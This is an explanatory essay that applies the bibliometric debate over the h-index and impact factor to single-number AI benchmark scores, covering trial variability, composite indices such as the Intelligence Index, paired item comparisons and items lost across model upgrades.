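# Do single-number scores hide what matters? The h-index debate applied to AI benchmark scores

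## What do the h-index and an aggregate benchmark score summarise?

The h-index summarises a scientist's publication record as the largest number h such that the scientist has h papers each cited by at least h later works. Universities and funding bodies consult it when they hire, promote and award grants. People who test artificial intelligence summarise their results in a similar way. They run a model on hundreds or thousands of test questions and then usually publish one figure, such as the percentage of correct answers. Bibliometricians, who study publications and citations statistically, have argued about the h-index for two decades, and some of their complaints seem to apply to any long list of results reduced to one number.

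### The h-index

When a scientist's papers are ranked from most to least cited, the h-index is the last position at which a paper has at least as many citations as its rank. If a scientist's five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations, the fourth paper qualifies with 4 citations but the fifth has only 3, so h = 4. If another scientist's papers have 25, 8, 5, 3 and 3 citations, the fourth paper is one citation short, so h = 3. The second scientist has a lower h-index despite having more citations in total, 44 against 30.

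The popular paper affected h only by filling the top position, and h would still be 3 if it had collected 2,500 citations. The physicist Jorge Hirsch intended this in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005). He wanted a measure to use in appointments and grant decisions, and he reviewed the existing options. A count of papers measures productivity but ignores whether the papers had any influence. A few "big hits" can inflate total citations, and they may be unrepresentative of someone who was one of many coauthors on them. The total also gives undue weight to review articles. Citations per paper rewards people who publish little. Counting the papers with more than, say, 50 citations avoids these faults, but the cut-off is arbitrary and would have to change with seniority. The h-index also counts papers above a cut-off, but the researcher's own record determines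 the cut-off.

Hirsch also considered listing the citation counts of a scientist's five most cited papers. He granted that this overcomes many of the disadvantages of the other options, but objected that five is an arbitrary choice and that a list is harder to obtain and compare than a single number. The list would have shown part of the citation distribution, and he rejected it partly for convenience.

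In 2005 anyone with access to the Web of Science, a citation database, could sort a colleague's papers by citations and read off h in a minute or two. The number also gives a rough idea of total citations, which Hirsch found to be typically between three and five times h squared, so an h-index of 20 suggests roughly 1,200 to 2,000 citations. As a guide for physicists at major American research universities, he suggested an h of about 10 to 12 for tenure and about 18 for a full professorship. He also warned that one number "can never give more than a rough approximation" to a person's profile, and asked readers to remember this when deciding on tenure. In *Superconductivity, What the H?*, Hirsch (2020) wrote that his index can "fail spectacularly". Bibliometricians have since called for its retirement, as in Leiden Madtrics' *Halt the h-index*, partly because it favours older researchers and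 fields where people publish and cite a lot.

### Why a few papers matter so much

Citations are very unevenly spread, as Hirsch's worry about big hits assumes. The mean is the total number of citations divided by the number of papers, and the median is the middle value when the papers are ranked by citations. Both of the five-paper records above have a median of 5, but their means are 6 and 8.8 because one record includes a paper with 25 citations. Statisticians call a distribution skewed when it has a long tail on one side, a stretch of rare, extreme values that pulls the mean away from the typical value.

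Real citation data are far more skewed than the toy example. Frachtenberg (2023), in *Citation analysis of computer systems papers*, counted citations to 2,088 papers from 50 conferences held in 2017, five years after publication. Among the papers with at least one citation, the mean was 55 and the median 23. Three quarters of them had 53 citations or fewer, so a paper with the mean number of citations would be in the top quarter. Seven papers had more than 1,000 citations each, and the most cited had 5,229. Those seven are about a third of one percent of the cited papers but have about a tenth or more of the citations.

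Journals have their own single number, the impact factor, which is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year. The 2016 impact factor is the number of citations received that year by everything the journal published in 2014 and 2015, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. In *The Journal Impact Factor*, Larivière and Sugimoto (2018) recalculated the figure for the biology journal *Cell*. They counted 26,570 citations and 869 articles and reviews, which gives 30.6, compared with the official value of 30.4.

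Larivière and Sugimoto checked four journals in biochemistry and molecular biology, including *Cell*, with impact factors from about 5 to about 30. In each, only 28% to 29% of papers reached the journal's average number of citations. Across all journals with an impact factor that year, the share was near 30% for most, and half of the papers reached the average in only 1.3% of journals.

A quirk in the formula exaggerates this a little. The top of the fraction includes citations to editorials and letters, as well as citations with errors that prevent a match to any particular paper, while the bottom counts only articles and reviews. This makes the average harder for an ordinary paper to reach. But the quirk adds about 10% to the impact factor of *Cell* and about 25% to that of the *FASEB Journal*, and the share of papers that reach the average is almost the same in both, so the skew must be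 the main cause. An impact factor of 30 therefore doesn't mean that a typical paper has 30 citations, even though the arithmetic is right.

### From one trial to one accuracy figure

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with a rule for marking the answers. An item is one question, task or scenario in the collection, and a trial is one attempt by a model at one item. The marking rule may be a program that checks whether code runs, another AI model with a list of criteria, or a human expert. The distinction between items and trials matters because a model's output varies from one run to the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% of the time on another. That percentage is the per-item success rate, the probability that a model succeeds at a given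 item on a single trial. Evaluators can't observe this rate directly, so they estimate it from several trials, or from just one.

In the invented example below, an evaluator tests three models on a benchmark of five items, with four trials per model on each item. Each cell shows how many of the four trials succeeded.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
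| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| Model C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 70% |

Model B's accuracy is the mean of its estimated success rates on the five items (0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5). These add up to 3, so the mean is 0.6, or 60%. Dividing the 12 successes by the 20 trials gives the same answer because every item had the same number of trials.

Each row of this table corresponds to a scientist's list of citation counts. The last column corresponds to the h-index and gives an aggregate score, which is any single number computed from a model's results on many items. Models A and B have the same aggregate score, but Model A solved three items every time and the other two never, while Model B was unreliable on all five. Other summaries (pass@k and pass^k) can show this difference.

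The same thing happens with real models. The US standards agency NIST, in *New Report* (2026), describes two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set was about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models' results on the table questions varied less between attempts at the same question than their results on the logic questions did, but varied more from one question to another.

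NIST also points out that a published accuracy could describe how well the model does on exactly these items, or how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions from which the items are supposedly a sample. In the invented table, a reader who cares only about those five items has to account for luck between trials when comparing 70% with 60%. A reader who treats the five as a sample of thousands also has to account for which five the evaluator happened to pick, so the margin of error should be wider. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the fixed items but not on the larger population. The headline percentage can be much the same under both interpretations, so a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone which one the evaluator means.

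### From benchmarks to a composite index

Many published rankings use a composite index, an aggregate score that combines several benchmarks. A current example is the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The benchmarks range from 40 to 3,000 items, and each item gets one, three or five trials. One model's score is based on about 6,250 trials at about 5,150 items.

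Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding benchmarks, shows how a single trial affects the index. It has 66 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each task has three trials, so there are 198 in all. If a model passes 99 trials, its benchmark score is 50%. The benchmark has a weight of 10% in the index, so this score contributes 5 points to the index's maximum of 100. One more pass would raise the benchmark score by about half a percentage point and the index by about 0.05 points.

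Other parts of the index use scores that already summarise several results, rather than a count of passes and fails. In AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out office workflows across several simulated apps, a model's score on each task is the percentage of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke any of the task's prohibitions. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, judges compare the work of pairs of models, and a formula turns the outcomes into a chess-style rating. Artificial Analysis then subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1, which it can average with the other scores. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5, the same score as a 50% pass rate in Terminal-Bench.

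Published category scores make it easy to see what an aggregate score can hide. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language models, lists the index for Mistral Large 4 as 26.0 in a snapshot from November 2026. The category scores he lists are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. The model's best category score is about three times its worst, and none of the four is especially close to 26.

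There is another way to build a composite, which helps when no two models have results on quite the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 benchmark scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They then looked for the capability numbers that best explain the scores they had. Their formula is

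score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty the predicted score is 50%. The scale needs an anchor, so they set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date.

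This calculation starts from whole-benchmark scores, which already leave out the results on individual items. Ho and colleagues assume that one number can capture a model's capabilities, though they say this is "of course not the case". They use the assumption because it is simple and because the resulting order of models roughly matches what experts think of them. Hirsch made a very similar trade-off when he proposed the h-index in 2005.

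A benchmark score is often harder to check than an h-index. A committee that distrusts a candidate's h-index can look up the papers and their citation counts. The equivalent for a benchmark is a table of every model's result on every item. Every benchmark run produces such item-level data, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticises evaluators for routinely discarding it once they have the aggregate score. To show that keeping the data is feasible, the paper presents an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Outside such collections, a reader often can't find out which items a model failed.

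Information is lost at each step of aggregation, from trial to item to benchmark to index, and whether an aggregate score is good enough depends on whether the decision at hand requires that information. A company choosing a model to write software would do better to use Mistral Large 4's coding score of 18.9 than its overall score of 26.0, and might also want to know how often the model fails at a task it completed the day before. An economist plotting ten years of AI progress needs one point per model and may lose very little by using the overall score.

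## What does the h-index leave out of a citation record?

Hirsch argued in 2005 that two scientists with a similar h are comparable in overall impact, even if their paper counts or citation totals are very different. Adler, Ewing and Taylor responded in *Citation Statistics* (2009), a report for the International Mathematical Union, with examples of hypothetical scientists who all have an h-index of 10. In one pair, both scientists have ten papers with 10 citations each, but one also has 90 papers with 9 citations each. In another pair, one scientist has ten papers with 10 citations each and the other has ten with 100 each.

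| Record | Papers | Total citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 papers with 10 citations | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, plus 90 papers with 9 citations | 100 | 910 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 10 papers with 100 citations | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

A hiring committee would probably not consider these three scientists equal. The mean puts the second scientist slightly below the first, which supports Hirsch's complaint that the mean rewards people who publish little.

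The report also describes a real mid-career mathematician with 84 papers and an h-index of 15, which means that 15 of the papers have at least 15 citations each. Someone who knows only the h-index can work out that those 15 papers have at least 225 citations in total, and that no other paper has more than 15. They can't tell that there are 69 other papers, or whether the most cited paper has 16 citations or 1,600.

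Hirsch supported his index by showing that Nobel laureates and members of the US National Academy of Sciences usually have a high h. Adler and colleagues object that a committee needs the reverse probability, which is how likely a person with a high h is to belong to one of these groups. The two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 physicists are laureates, and that 9 of those 10 have an h above 40, compared with 1 in 100 of the other physicists. About 109 physicists then have an h above 40, and only 9 of them are laureates. Adler and colleagues also give little weight to the correlation of h with paper counts and citation totals, because all of these come from the same list of publications.

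An assessor needs to know why a paper was cited, and citation counts don't record that. People cite a paper to acknowledge an intellectual debt, but also to point to a convenient explanation or to warn readers about a mistake. Publishing the whole distribution wouldn't recover these reasons, but it would show how citations are spread across a scientist's papers. Adler and colleagues think that indices are popular precisely because they drop this information and reduce each record to one number, which lets any two scientists be ranked.

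### From journal averages to individual papers

Some institutions judge a paper by its journal's impact factor instead of its own citations. Mathematicians told Adler and colleagues about a university that triples research support for papers in 30 top journals, chosen by impact factor alone. A department elsewhere multiplies each person's paper count by the journals' impact factors.

To test this practice, the report compares two journals of the American Mathematical Society, the *Proceedings*, which publishes short papers, and the *Transactions*, which publishes longer and usually more substantial ones. It counted citations made in 2005 to papers from 2000 to 2004. The 2,381 papers in the *Proceedings* had 0.434 citations on average, and the 1,165 in the *Transactions* had 0.846, about twice as many. Yet if someone picks one paper at random from each journal, the *Proceedings* paper has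 at least as many citations as the other 62% of the time. This figure is calculated by multiplying, for each possible citation count, the share of *Transactions* papers with exactly that count by the share of *Proceedings* papers with that count or more, then adding up the results. In the same comparison with the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society*, whose average was six times that of the *Proceedings*, the *Proceedings* paper had at least as many citations 32% of the time.

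The 62% depends heavily on ties. Most mathematics papers have few or no citations after so short a time, and when neither paper has any, the calculation counts the tie in favour of the *Proceedings*. If, for example, 40% of the pairs were ties, the *Proceedings* paper would win 22% of the time and the *Transactions* paper 38%, so the journal with the higher average would still have an advantage. The report is right that anyone who calls the *Transactions* paper better will be wrong more often than right, but someone who always chose the *Proceedings* paper would be wrong even more often. According to a footnote, the journals become easier to tell apart when citations have more years to accumulate.

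Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, generalised the calculation and split the ties evenly. Their index is the probability that a random paper from journal A has more citations than a random paper from journal B, with each tie counting as half a win:

S = Σ [P_A(more than c) + ½ P_A(exactly c)] × P_B(exactly c)

The sum runs over every citation count c, and each P is the share of that journal's papers with the stated number of citations. The formula works for any two lists of citation counts, including the five-paper records in the previous section. The first scientist's papers had 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations, and the second's had 25, 8, 5, 3 and 3. Of the 25 ways to pair a paper from each record, the first scientist wins 11 and ties 4. Counting each tie as half a win gives 13 out of 25, or 52%, so the first scientist is slightly ahead, although the second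 has the higher mean.

Milojević and colleagues computed the index for 15,906 journals, using citations received in 2010. A journal with twice the impact factor of another has an index of about 70% relative to the other, and the index passes 90% only when one impact factor is about six times the other. A random paper in *Nature* is cited more than one in *PLOS ONE* 93% of the time, but more than one in *Science* only 56% of the time. The most extreme exception is *Acta Crystallographica Section A*. It had one of the two highest impact factors that year because a single article about a widely used software package had 6,890 citations. The journal's next most cited article had 21, and a random paper from it had only a 5% chance of being cited more than a random paper from *Nature*.

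Such exceptions are rare. If x is the higher impact factor divided by the lower one, the index for most pairs is close to 1/(1 + x^−1.23), so the two impact factors are nearly enough to calculate it. Journals with the same impact factor usually have similar citation distributions, so the average loses less information about journals than one might expect from the skew of those distributions. When one journal has twice the impact factor of another, its paper is the more cited in about seven comparisons in ten, but people read the doubled figure as a guarantee about each paper.

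### How much of h is just a citation count?

A similar regularity holds for individual scientists. According to *Critique of Hirsch's Citation Index* (Yong, 2014), if we know only a scientist's total number of citations, N, we should expect their h-index to be about 0.54 times the square root of N.

A citation record can be drawn as rows of boxes, with one row per paper, one box per citation, and the longest rows at the top. The largest square of boxes that fits into the top left corner is called the Durfee square in combinatorics, and the length of its side is the h-index. The square contains h² boxes, so h can't be more than the square root of N, the total number of citations.

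Yong then assumed that every way of dividing N citations among papers is equally likely. Five citations, for example, can form seven different records:

- one paper with 5
- papers with 4 and 1
- papers with 3 and 2
- papers with 3, 1 and 1
- papers with 2, 2 and 1
- papers with 2, 1, 1 and 1
- five papers with 1 each

Only the third and the fifth have an h of 2, and the rest have an h of 1. So the probability of h = 2 is two in seven.

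For larger totals nobody has to list the records. Any diagram with an h of k consists of a k-by-k square, a piece to its right with at most k rows, and a piece below it with at most k columns. Counting the possible pieces gives the number of diagrams with that h, which is the coefficient of x^N in

x^(k²) / [(1 − x)² (1 − x²)² … (1 − x^k)²]

The probability of a given h is the number of diagrams with that h divided by the number of all possible diagrams. By a 1998 theorem, when the total number of citations N is large, the most common h is roughly (√6 × ln 2 / π) × √N, or about 0.54√N. For 1,000 citations, that is about 17, and about 98% of the possible records have an h between 13 and 20.

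Real citations don't fall at random like this, and Yong presents the assumption as a rough simplification, but it works well for mathematicians. Among all 119 mathematicians in the National Academy of Sciences, the correlation between the estimate and the actual h was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It rose to 0.95 when he removed citations to books. The record of Richard Stanley, who works on combinatorics, shows why books matter. He had 6,510 citations, which gives an estimate of 43.6, but his h was 35. Textbooks accounted for 3,237 of the citations. Without them, the estimate falls to 30.9 and his h to 32.

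The rule is less accurate outside mathematics and for very famous researchers. For scholars with more than 10,000 citations, the estimate is nearly always too high, and in some areas of engineering and biology it is often too high by half or more. Famous researchers tend to have a textbook or a celebrated article that still gains citations without raising h.

Physicists' citation records follow almost the same rule. Redner (2010), in *On the meaning of the h-index*, examined 255 theorists in condensed matter and statistical physics and found that the square root of a person's total citations is very nearly twice their h. For most of them, the square root and 2h were within 20% of each other. Total citations are therefore about 4h², while Yong's rule gives about 3.4h². Both are within the range of 3h² to 5h² that Hirsch had reported.

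If either rule were exact, ranking scientists by h would give the same order as ranking them by total citations, and h would add nothing. Yong gives the example of two mathematicians up for tenure, one with 100 citations and an h of 6 and the other with 50 citations and an h of 4. The rule predicts h values of 5.4 and 3.8 from the totals alone, so a committee that cites both total citations and h in favour of the first candidate is mostly counting the same evidence twice.

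But these correlations come from groups whose totals range from a few hundred citations to over 10,000, and almost any two measures of output would agree fairly well over such a range. Candidates for one job are more alike. When their totals are about equal, the rule predicts the same h for all of them, so any differences in h come from how the citations are spread across papers. *Comment* (Lehmann, Lautrup and Jackson, 2009), a response to the mathematicians' report, gives an example where this difference is as large as it can be. Author A has ten papers with 100 citations each, while Author B has one paper with 1,000 citations and nine with none. Their totals and means are identical, but A has an h of 10 and B has an h of 1.

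The h-index and the total citation count each add information that the other lacks. Two of the physicists in Redner's tables have an h of 27. One has 1,966 citations, with 197 and 191 for the top two papers. The other has 4,903, with 2,004 for the top paper and 371 for the next. A reader who knows both the total and h can tell that the second record includes a blockbuster, but couldn't tell from either number alone. Redner suggests looking for outstanding researchers among the people whose totals are far above 4h². Only some of the people he found there were the main force behind a famous paper, while others had joined a more senior author or written a well-timed review.

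The arithmetic doesn't settle who is better either. Lehmann and colleagues calculated that A's record is about a billion times less likely than B's if both are random draws from the citation distribution in high-energy physics. That might persuade some people to prefer A. Others care most about landmark papers and would prefer B, and Lehmann and colleagues accept that no calculation will change those people's minds.

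### The dispute over prediction

Most decisions about tenure and grants depend on what a scientist will do next, as Physics Today's *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* observes. An index could leave out most of a citation record and still be useful if it kept the part that carries over into future work. Hirsch believed that the h-index does this, and argued against a group of physicists who had found it almost useless.

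Lehmann, Jackson and Lautrup (2005), in *Measures and Mismeasures of Scientific Quality*, tested how well different measures tell scientists apart. They sorted 5,787 authors in theoretical high-energy physics, each with at least 25 papers, into ten equal groups by a given measure, such as mean citations per paper. For each group, they calculated how often a paper receives few or many citations. They then used Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, to calculate which group each author's full record probably came from. If the measure is good, this is the group the author was originally sorted into.

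As a check, they also sorted the authors alphabetically, which should fail. On a scale where 0 means the group is always clear and 1 means a pure guess, alphabetical order scored 0.998. The number of papers per year scored 0.919 and h divided by career length scored 0.855, not much better than alphabetical order. The mean, the median and the citations of the top paper all scored between 0.49 and 0.58. Lehmann, Jackson and Lautrup's *A Quantitative Analysis of Measures of Quality in Science*, a fuller analysis of 6,737 authors, reached the same conclusion. Dividing h by the number of papers instead of career length helped, but it still did worse than the mean and median. Even the best measures needed about 50 papers to place an author reliably, which is more than many job candidates have.

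In *Does the h-index have predictive power?*, Hirsch (2007) picked 50 physicists who had started publishing around 1980 and calculated four measures for the first 12 years of each career. He then compared these with the citations to papers they published in the next 12 years. The correlation was 0.60 for h, 0.53 for total citations and 0.21 for mean citations per paper. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which is 36% for h and about 4% for the mean.

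The two results are compatible because Lehmann and colleagues asked whether a measure identifies the citation pattern of an existing record, while Hirsch asked whether an early record predicts a later one. A measure can describe a researcher's past record precisely and still be a poor predictor of the later one if the pattern it describes doesn't last.

Each test also favours the measure that did best on it. Lehmann and colleagues treat a record as a series of random draws from a distribution of citations per paper, which the mean and median summarise. Their main version of h also depends on career length, which a list of citation counts doesn't show. Hirsch's target is a total, which is larger for people who write more papers. Writing more papers usually raises h too, but not the mean. He partly answered this objection by checking how well each measure predicts its own later value, and found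 correlations of 0.61 for h and 0.23 for the mean.

Lehmann and colleagues have some evidence that citation patterns last. In one group of 674 authors, each author's first 25 papers averaged 12.8 citations, and all their papers averaged 11.3. But these are averages over the whole group, so one person's decline can cancel out another's improvement. Hirsch's test follows individuals and is more relevant to a hiring committee.

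Hirsch's case for h over total citations is weaker. The gap between 0.60 and 0.53 is small for a sample of 50 people. In a second sample, of physicists elected to a fellowship in 1995, the figures were 0.49 and 0.43. When he combined the two measures, the best prediction gave total citations a small negative weight, so of two physicists with the same h, the one with fewer citations would be expected to do better later. He attributed this to the coauthored "big hits" that had worried him in 2005.

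In *Future publication success in science is better predicted by traditional measures*, Honekopp and Khan used the records of 85 cancer researchers up to 2000 to predict how well the researchers did afterwards. The best predictor combined the number of papers published with the average citations per paper, and it outperformed h. This fits with both earlier results, since average citations per paper may be a poor predictor alone but a useful one when combined with a count of papers.

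Many forecasts of h look impressive partly because h can never fall. A scientist with an h of 20 today will have an h of at least 20 in five years even if they never publish again. *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* (2013) found that models predict future h well largely for this reason, and predict its growth much less accurately. In Hirsch's data, the correlation between h after 12 years and h after 24 years was 0.91, but much of that arises because the later h includes the first 12 years. His figure of 0.60 avoids this problem because it includes only citations to new papers.

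### Awards and very long author lists

All of these tests evaluate one citation measure against another. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared h with scientific awards instead, from Nobel prizes to membership of national academies. They took the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. For each year, they ranked the researchers by h and by the number of awards won so far, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings put every pair of researchers in the same order and 0 if they disagree on as many pairs as they agree on.

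In physics, τ fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019, so h no longer indicated which of these physicists had more awards. In biology, computer science and economics, τ was still between 0.20 and 0.27 in 2019. The average across all four fields and two citation databases fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. Total citations were slightly worse than h in 2019, at 0.14, and the mean that Lehmann and colleagues had recommended was lower still, at 0.11.

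The sample includes only people at the top of their fields, and three quarters of them had no award on the list. The result therefore shows only that h had stopped being useful for comparing leading physicists with one another, which it had once done moderately well. It may still separate a leading physicist from an average one.

Koltun and Hafner link the decline to longer author lists. Among the highly cited physicists, the average number of coauthors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019, mainly because large experiments list every member of the collaboration on every paper. Each member gets full credit for all the citations, so hundreds of people can have a very high h-index from the same papers. But the decline remained when Koltun and Hafner excluded everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors per paper, so giant collaborations can't be the whole explanation.

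Dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating h largely solves the problem. A paper with 1,000 citations and 500 authors then counts as having two citations. Koltun and Hafner call the resulting measure h-frac. Using it instead of h doubles the average τ in 2019 to 0.32 and, in one of the databases, raises τ for physics from 0.00 to 0.43. Leaving out ties, the scientist with more awards has the higher h in about 63% of pairs and the higher h-frac in about 75%. Like h, h-frac is a single number that discards most of the citation distribution. It does better because it includes the number of authors, which a full chart of someone's citation counts would also omit.

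## How does a benchmark item differ from a paper?

In bibliometrics, the closest measure to a model's accuracy is a journal's impact factor, not the h-index, because both are averages, over items and articles respectively. An h-index would be useless for right-or-wrong items because each item scores 0 or 1, so every model with at least one right answer would have an h of 1.

Complaints specific to h, such as that it can never fall, therefore don't apply to accuracy, but complaints about averages might. One is that an average hides the shape of a skewed distribution, and critics of the impact factor want journals to publish the median or the whole distribution instead. Neither would add much to accuracy when the model tries each item once. The distribution then has only two bars, right and wrong, and accuracy already gives the height of both. The median is "right" for every model with an accuracy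 above 50%. With one trial per item, accuracy leaves out only which items the model got right, but several trials would make the distribution more informative.

### How much one item can change

Citations have no upper limit, so a single paper can transform a journal's average. Antonoyiannakis (2019), in *Impact Factor volatility to a single paper*, gives the size of the effect as

change in average = (c − f) / (N + 1)

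where c is the number of citations to the extra paper, f is the average without it, and N is the number of other papers. In 2017 the most cited paper in *CA: A Cancer Journal for Clinicians* had 3,790 citations. Without it, the journal's average would have been 171.8. The journal had published only about 53 papers in the two years that count, so this paper added (3,790 − 171.8) / 53, or about 68, and brought the average to 240.1. Few cases are this extreme, but at 818 of the 11,639 journals in the study the top paper raised the average by more than a quarter.

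The same formula works for accuracy, except that c can only be 0 or 1. If a model has solved half of 52 items, solving a 53rd raises its accuracy by 0.5/53, or about 0.9 percentage points. On a finished benchmark with N items, turning one wrong answer into a right one adds exactly 1/N. A single success therefore can't inflate accuracy the way a highly cited paper inflates an impact factor, though it can inflate the score on benchmarks that use an open-ended scale, such as money earned.

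Some bibliometricians have deliberately designed citation measures that count each paper as a hit or a miss, as accuracy does with benchmark items. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012) compares 500 universities on measures that include the average citation score of their papers, adjusted for field, and the share of their papers that are among the 10% most cited in their field. The University of Göttingen came 2nd on the average because of one paper with over 16,000 citations, without which it would have come 219th. It came 238th on the share, where that paper counted as only one hit. The ranking's compilers preferred the share for this reason. But the share has the same drawback as accuracy, because it ignores differences among hits. A paper with 16,000 citations counts the same as one that barely made the top 10%, just as a correct answer on a benchmark counts the same whether it came from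 an elegant proof or a lucky guess.

Each benchmark item can add only a limited amount to a score, but people can still read too much into one item. *Nefarious Numbers* (2010) describes a message congratulating a journal's editors and contributors on a 1.7% rise in its impact factor. The rise came from one additional citation to one of the journal's 145 articles. On a benchmark of 145 items, one more right answer adds about 0.7 percentage points, and models on leaderboards often differ by less than that.

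### Every model takes the same test

Scientists each write their own papers, so their citation averages are hard to compare. In the Leiden ranking, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Massachusetts Medical School averaged almost the same number of citations per paper, 14.46 and 14.37. But medical papers are typically cited more than papers in most of MIT's fields. After adjustment for field, MIT ranked 1st and the medical school 50th. Two models tested on the same benchmark need no such adjustment, because they answer the same items.

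Hirsch objected that citations per paper reward people who publish little, and Antonoyiannakis argues that the impact factor gives editors of prestigious journals a reason to publish few papers and turn down risky ones. A model can't raise its average benchmark score by doing less, because it has to attempt every item and a skipped item normally counts as a failure.

A benchmark's maker chooses its items, whereas no single person decides what all scientists write about. This gives the maker more influence. If the items favour one model's strengths, they do so in every comparison that uses the benchmark.

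Shared items also make a paired comparison possible, in which an evaluator compares two models item by item. The mathematicians' 62% calculation had to pair unrelated papers at random, because no paper appears in two journals. Suppose that Model A gets 80 of 100 items right and Model B gets 90 of the same items right. These totals are compatible with very different results on individual items:

| | No items lost | Five items lost | Ten items lost |
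|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Only B right | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Only A right | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| A does at least as well as B | 90 | 85 | 80 |

In the first column, B solves everything that A solves, plus ten more items. In the last, B solves all 20 items that A fails, but fails ten that A solves. B can't lose more than ten, because it fails only ten items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls such losses negative flips and measures them as a share of the items that the older model got right. By that measure, B loses between 0% and 12.5% of A's successes.

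The bottom row shows that A does at least as well as B on 80% to 90% of the items, but most of those items are ties, so the row doesn't show that the ten-point gap means little. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, B's share of the wins is 55% in every column. This share depends only on the accuracy gap, so the gap is enough to tell which model does better overall. Someone who depends on particular items and is about to replace A with B also needs to know which column applies.

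The columns also differ in how strongly they suggest that B is better at this kind of item in general. If the models were equally good, each item that only one of them solves would be like a coin toss. A 10–0 split in either direction would happen about one time in 500, but a split at least as uneven as 20–10 would happen about one time in ten. Readers can't do this calculation if an evaluator publishes only the 80% and 90% scores.

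### Citations accumulate, but trials can start again

A paper gains citations over time, and some of them come because it or its author is already well known. Adler and colleagues mention the cited author's prestige as one reason people choose one reference over another. Nobody can find out how many citations the same paper would have received if its author had been unknown. When a model is tested on a benchmark item, an earlier success doesn't make the next one more likely, as long as each trial starts afresh and the model doesn't change. Benchmark scores therefore have no direct equivalent of the bias of citation counts towards older work, and evaluators can measure how much luck affects a result by running the item again.

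Evaluators need to run each question several times to tell a real loss from an unlucky trial. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two small open models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each. He compared the changes in success rate between the models with the changes found by the conventional method, a single run of each model in which it always picks its most probable next word. The single runs showed no change on 179 of the 425 questions that changed reliably over ten trials. They differed on 329 questions, but 83 of those had no reliable change.

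### Items lost in an upgrade

Across those 2,000 questions, Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3. Cacioli classed Llama 3.1 as reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, so the small overall gain came from much larger gains and losses that mostly cancelled out. He also shuffled the results between the two versions to see how many losses would appear by chance, and found more losses in the real results. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, with losses on 12.7% of questions, but shuffling could produce that many losses, so the evidence for real losses is much weaker for Qwen.

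There is stronger evidence of the same pattern in larger commercial models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in July and August 2026. They ran 900 items 50 times on each model: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. They counted an item as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall passed a statistical test.

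| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
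| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

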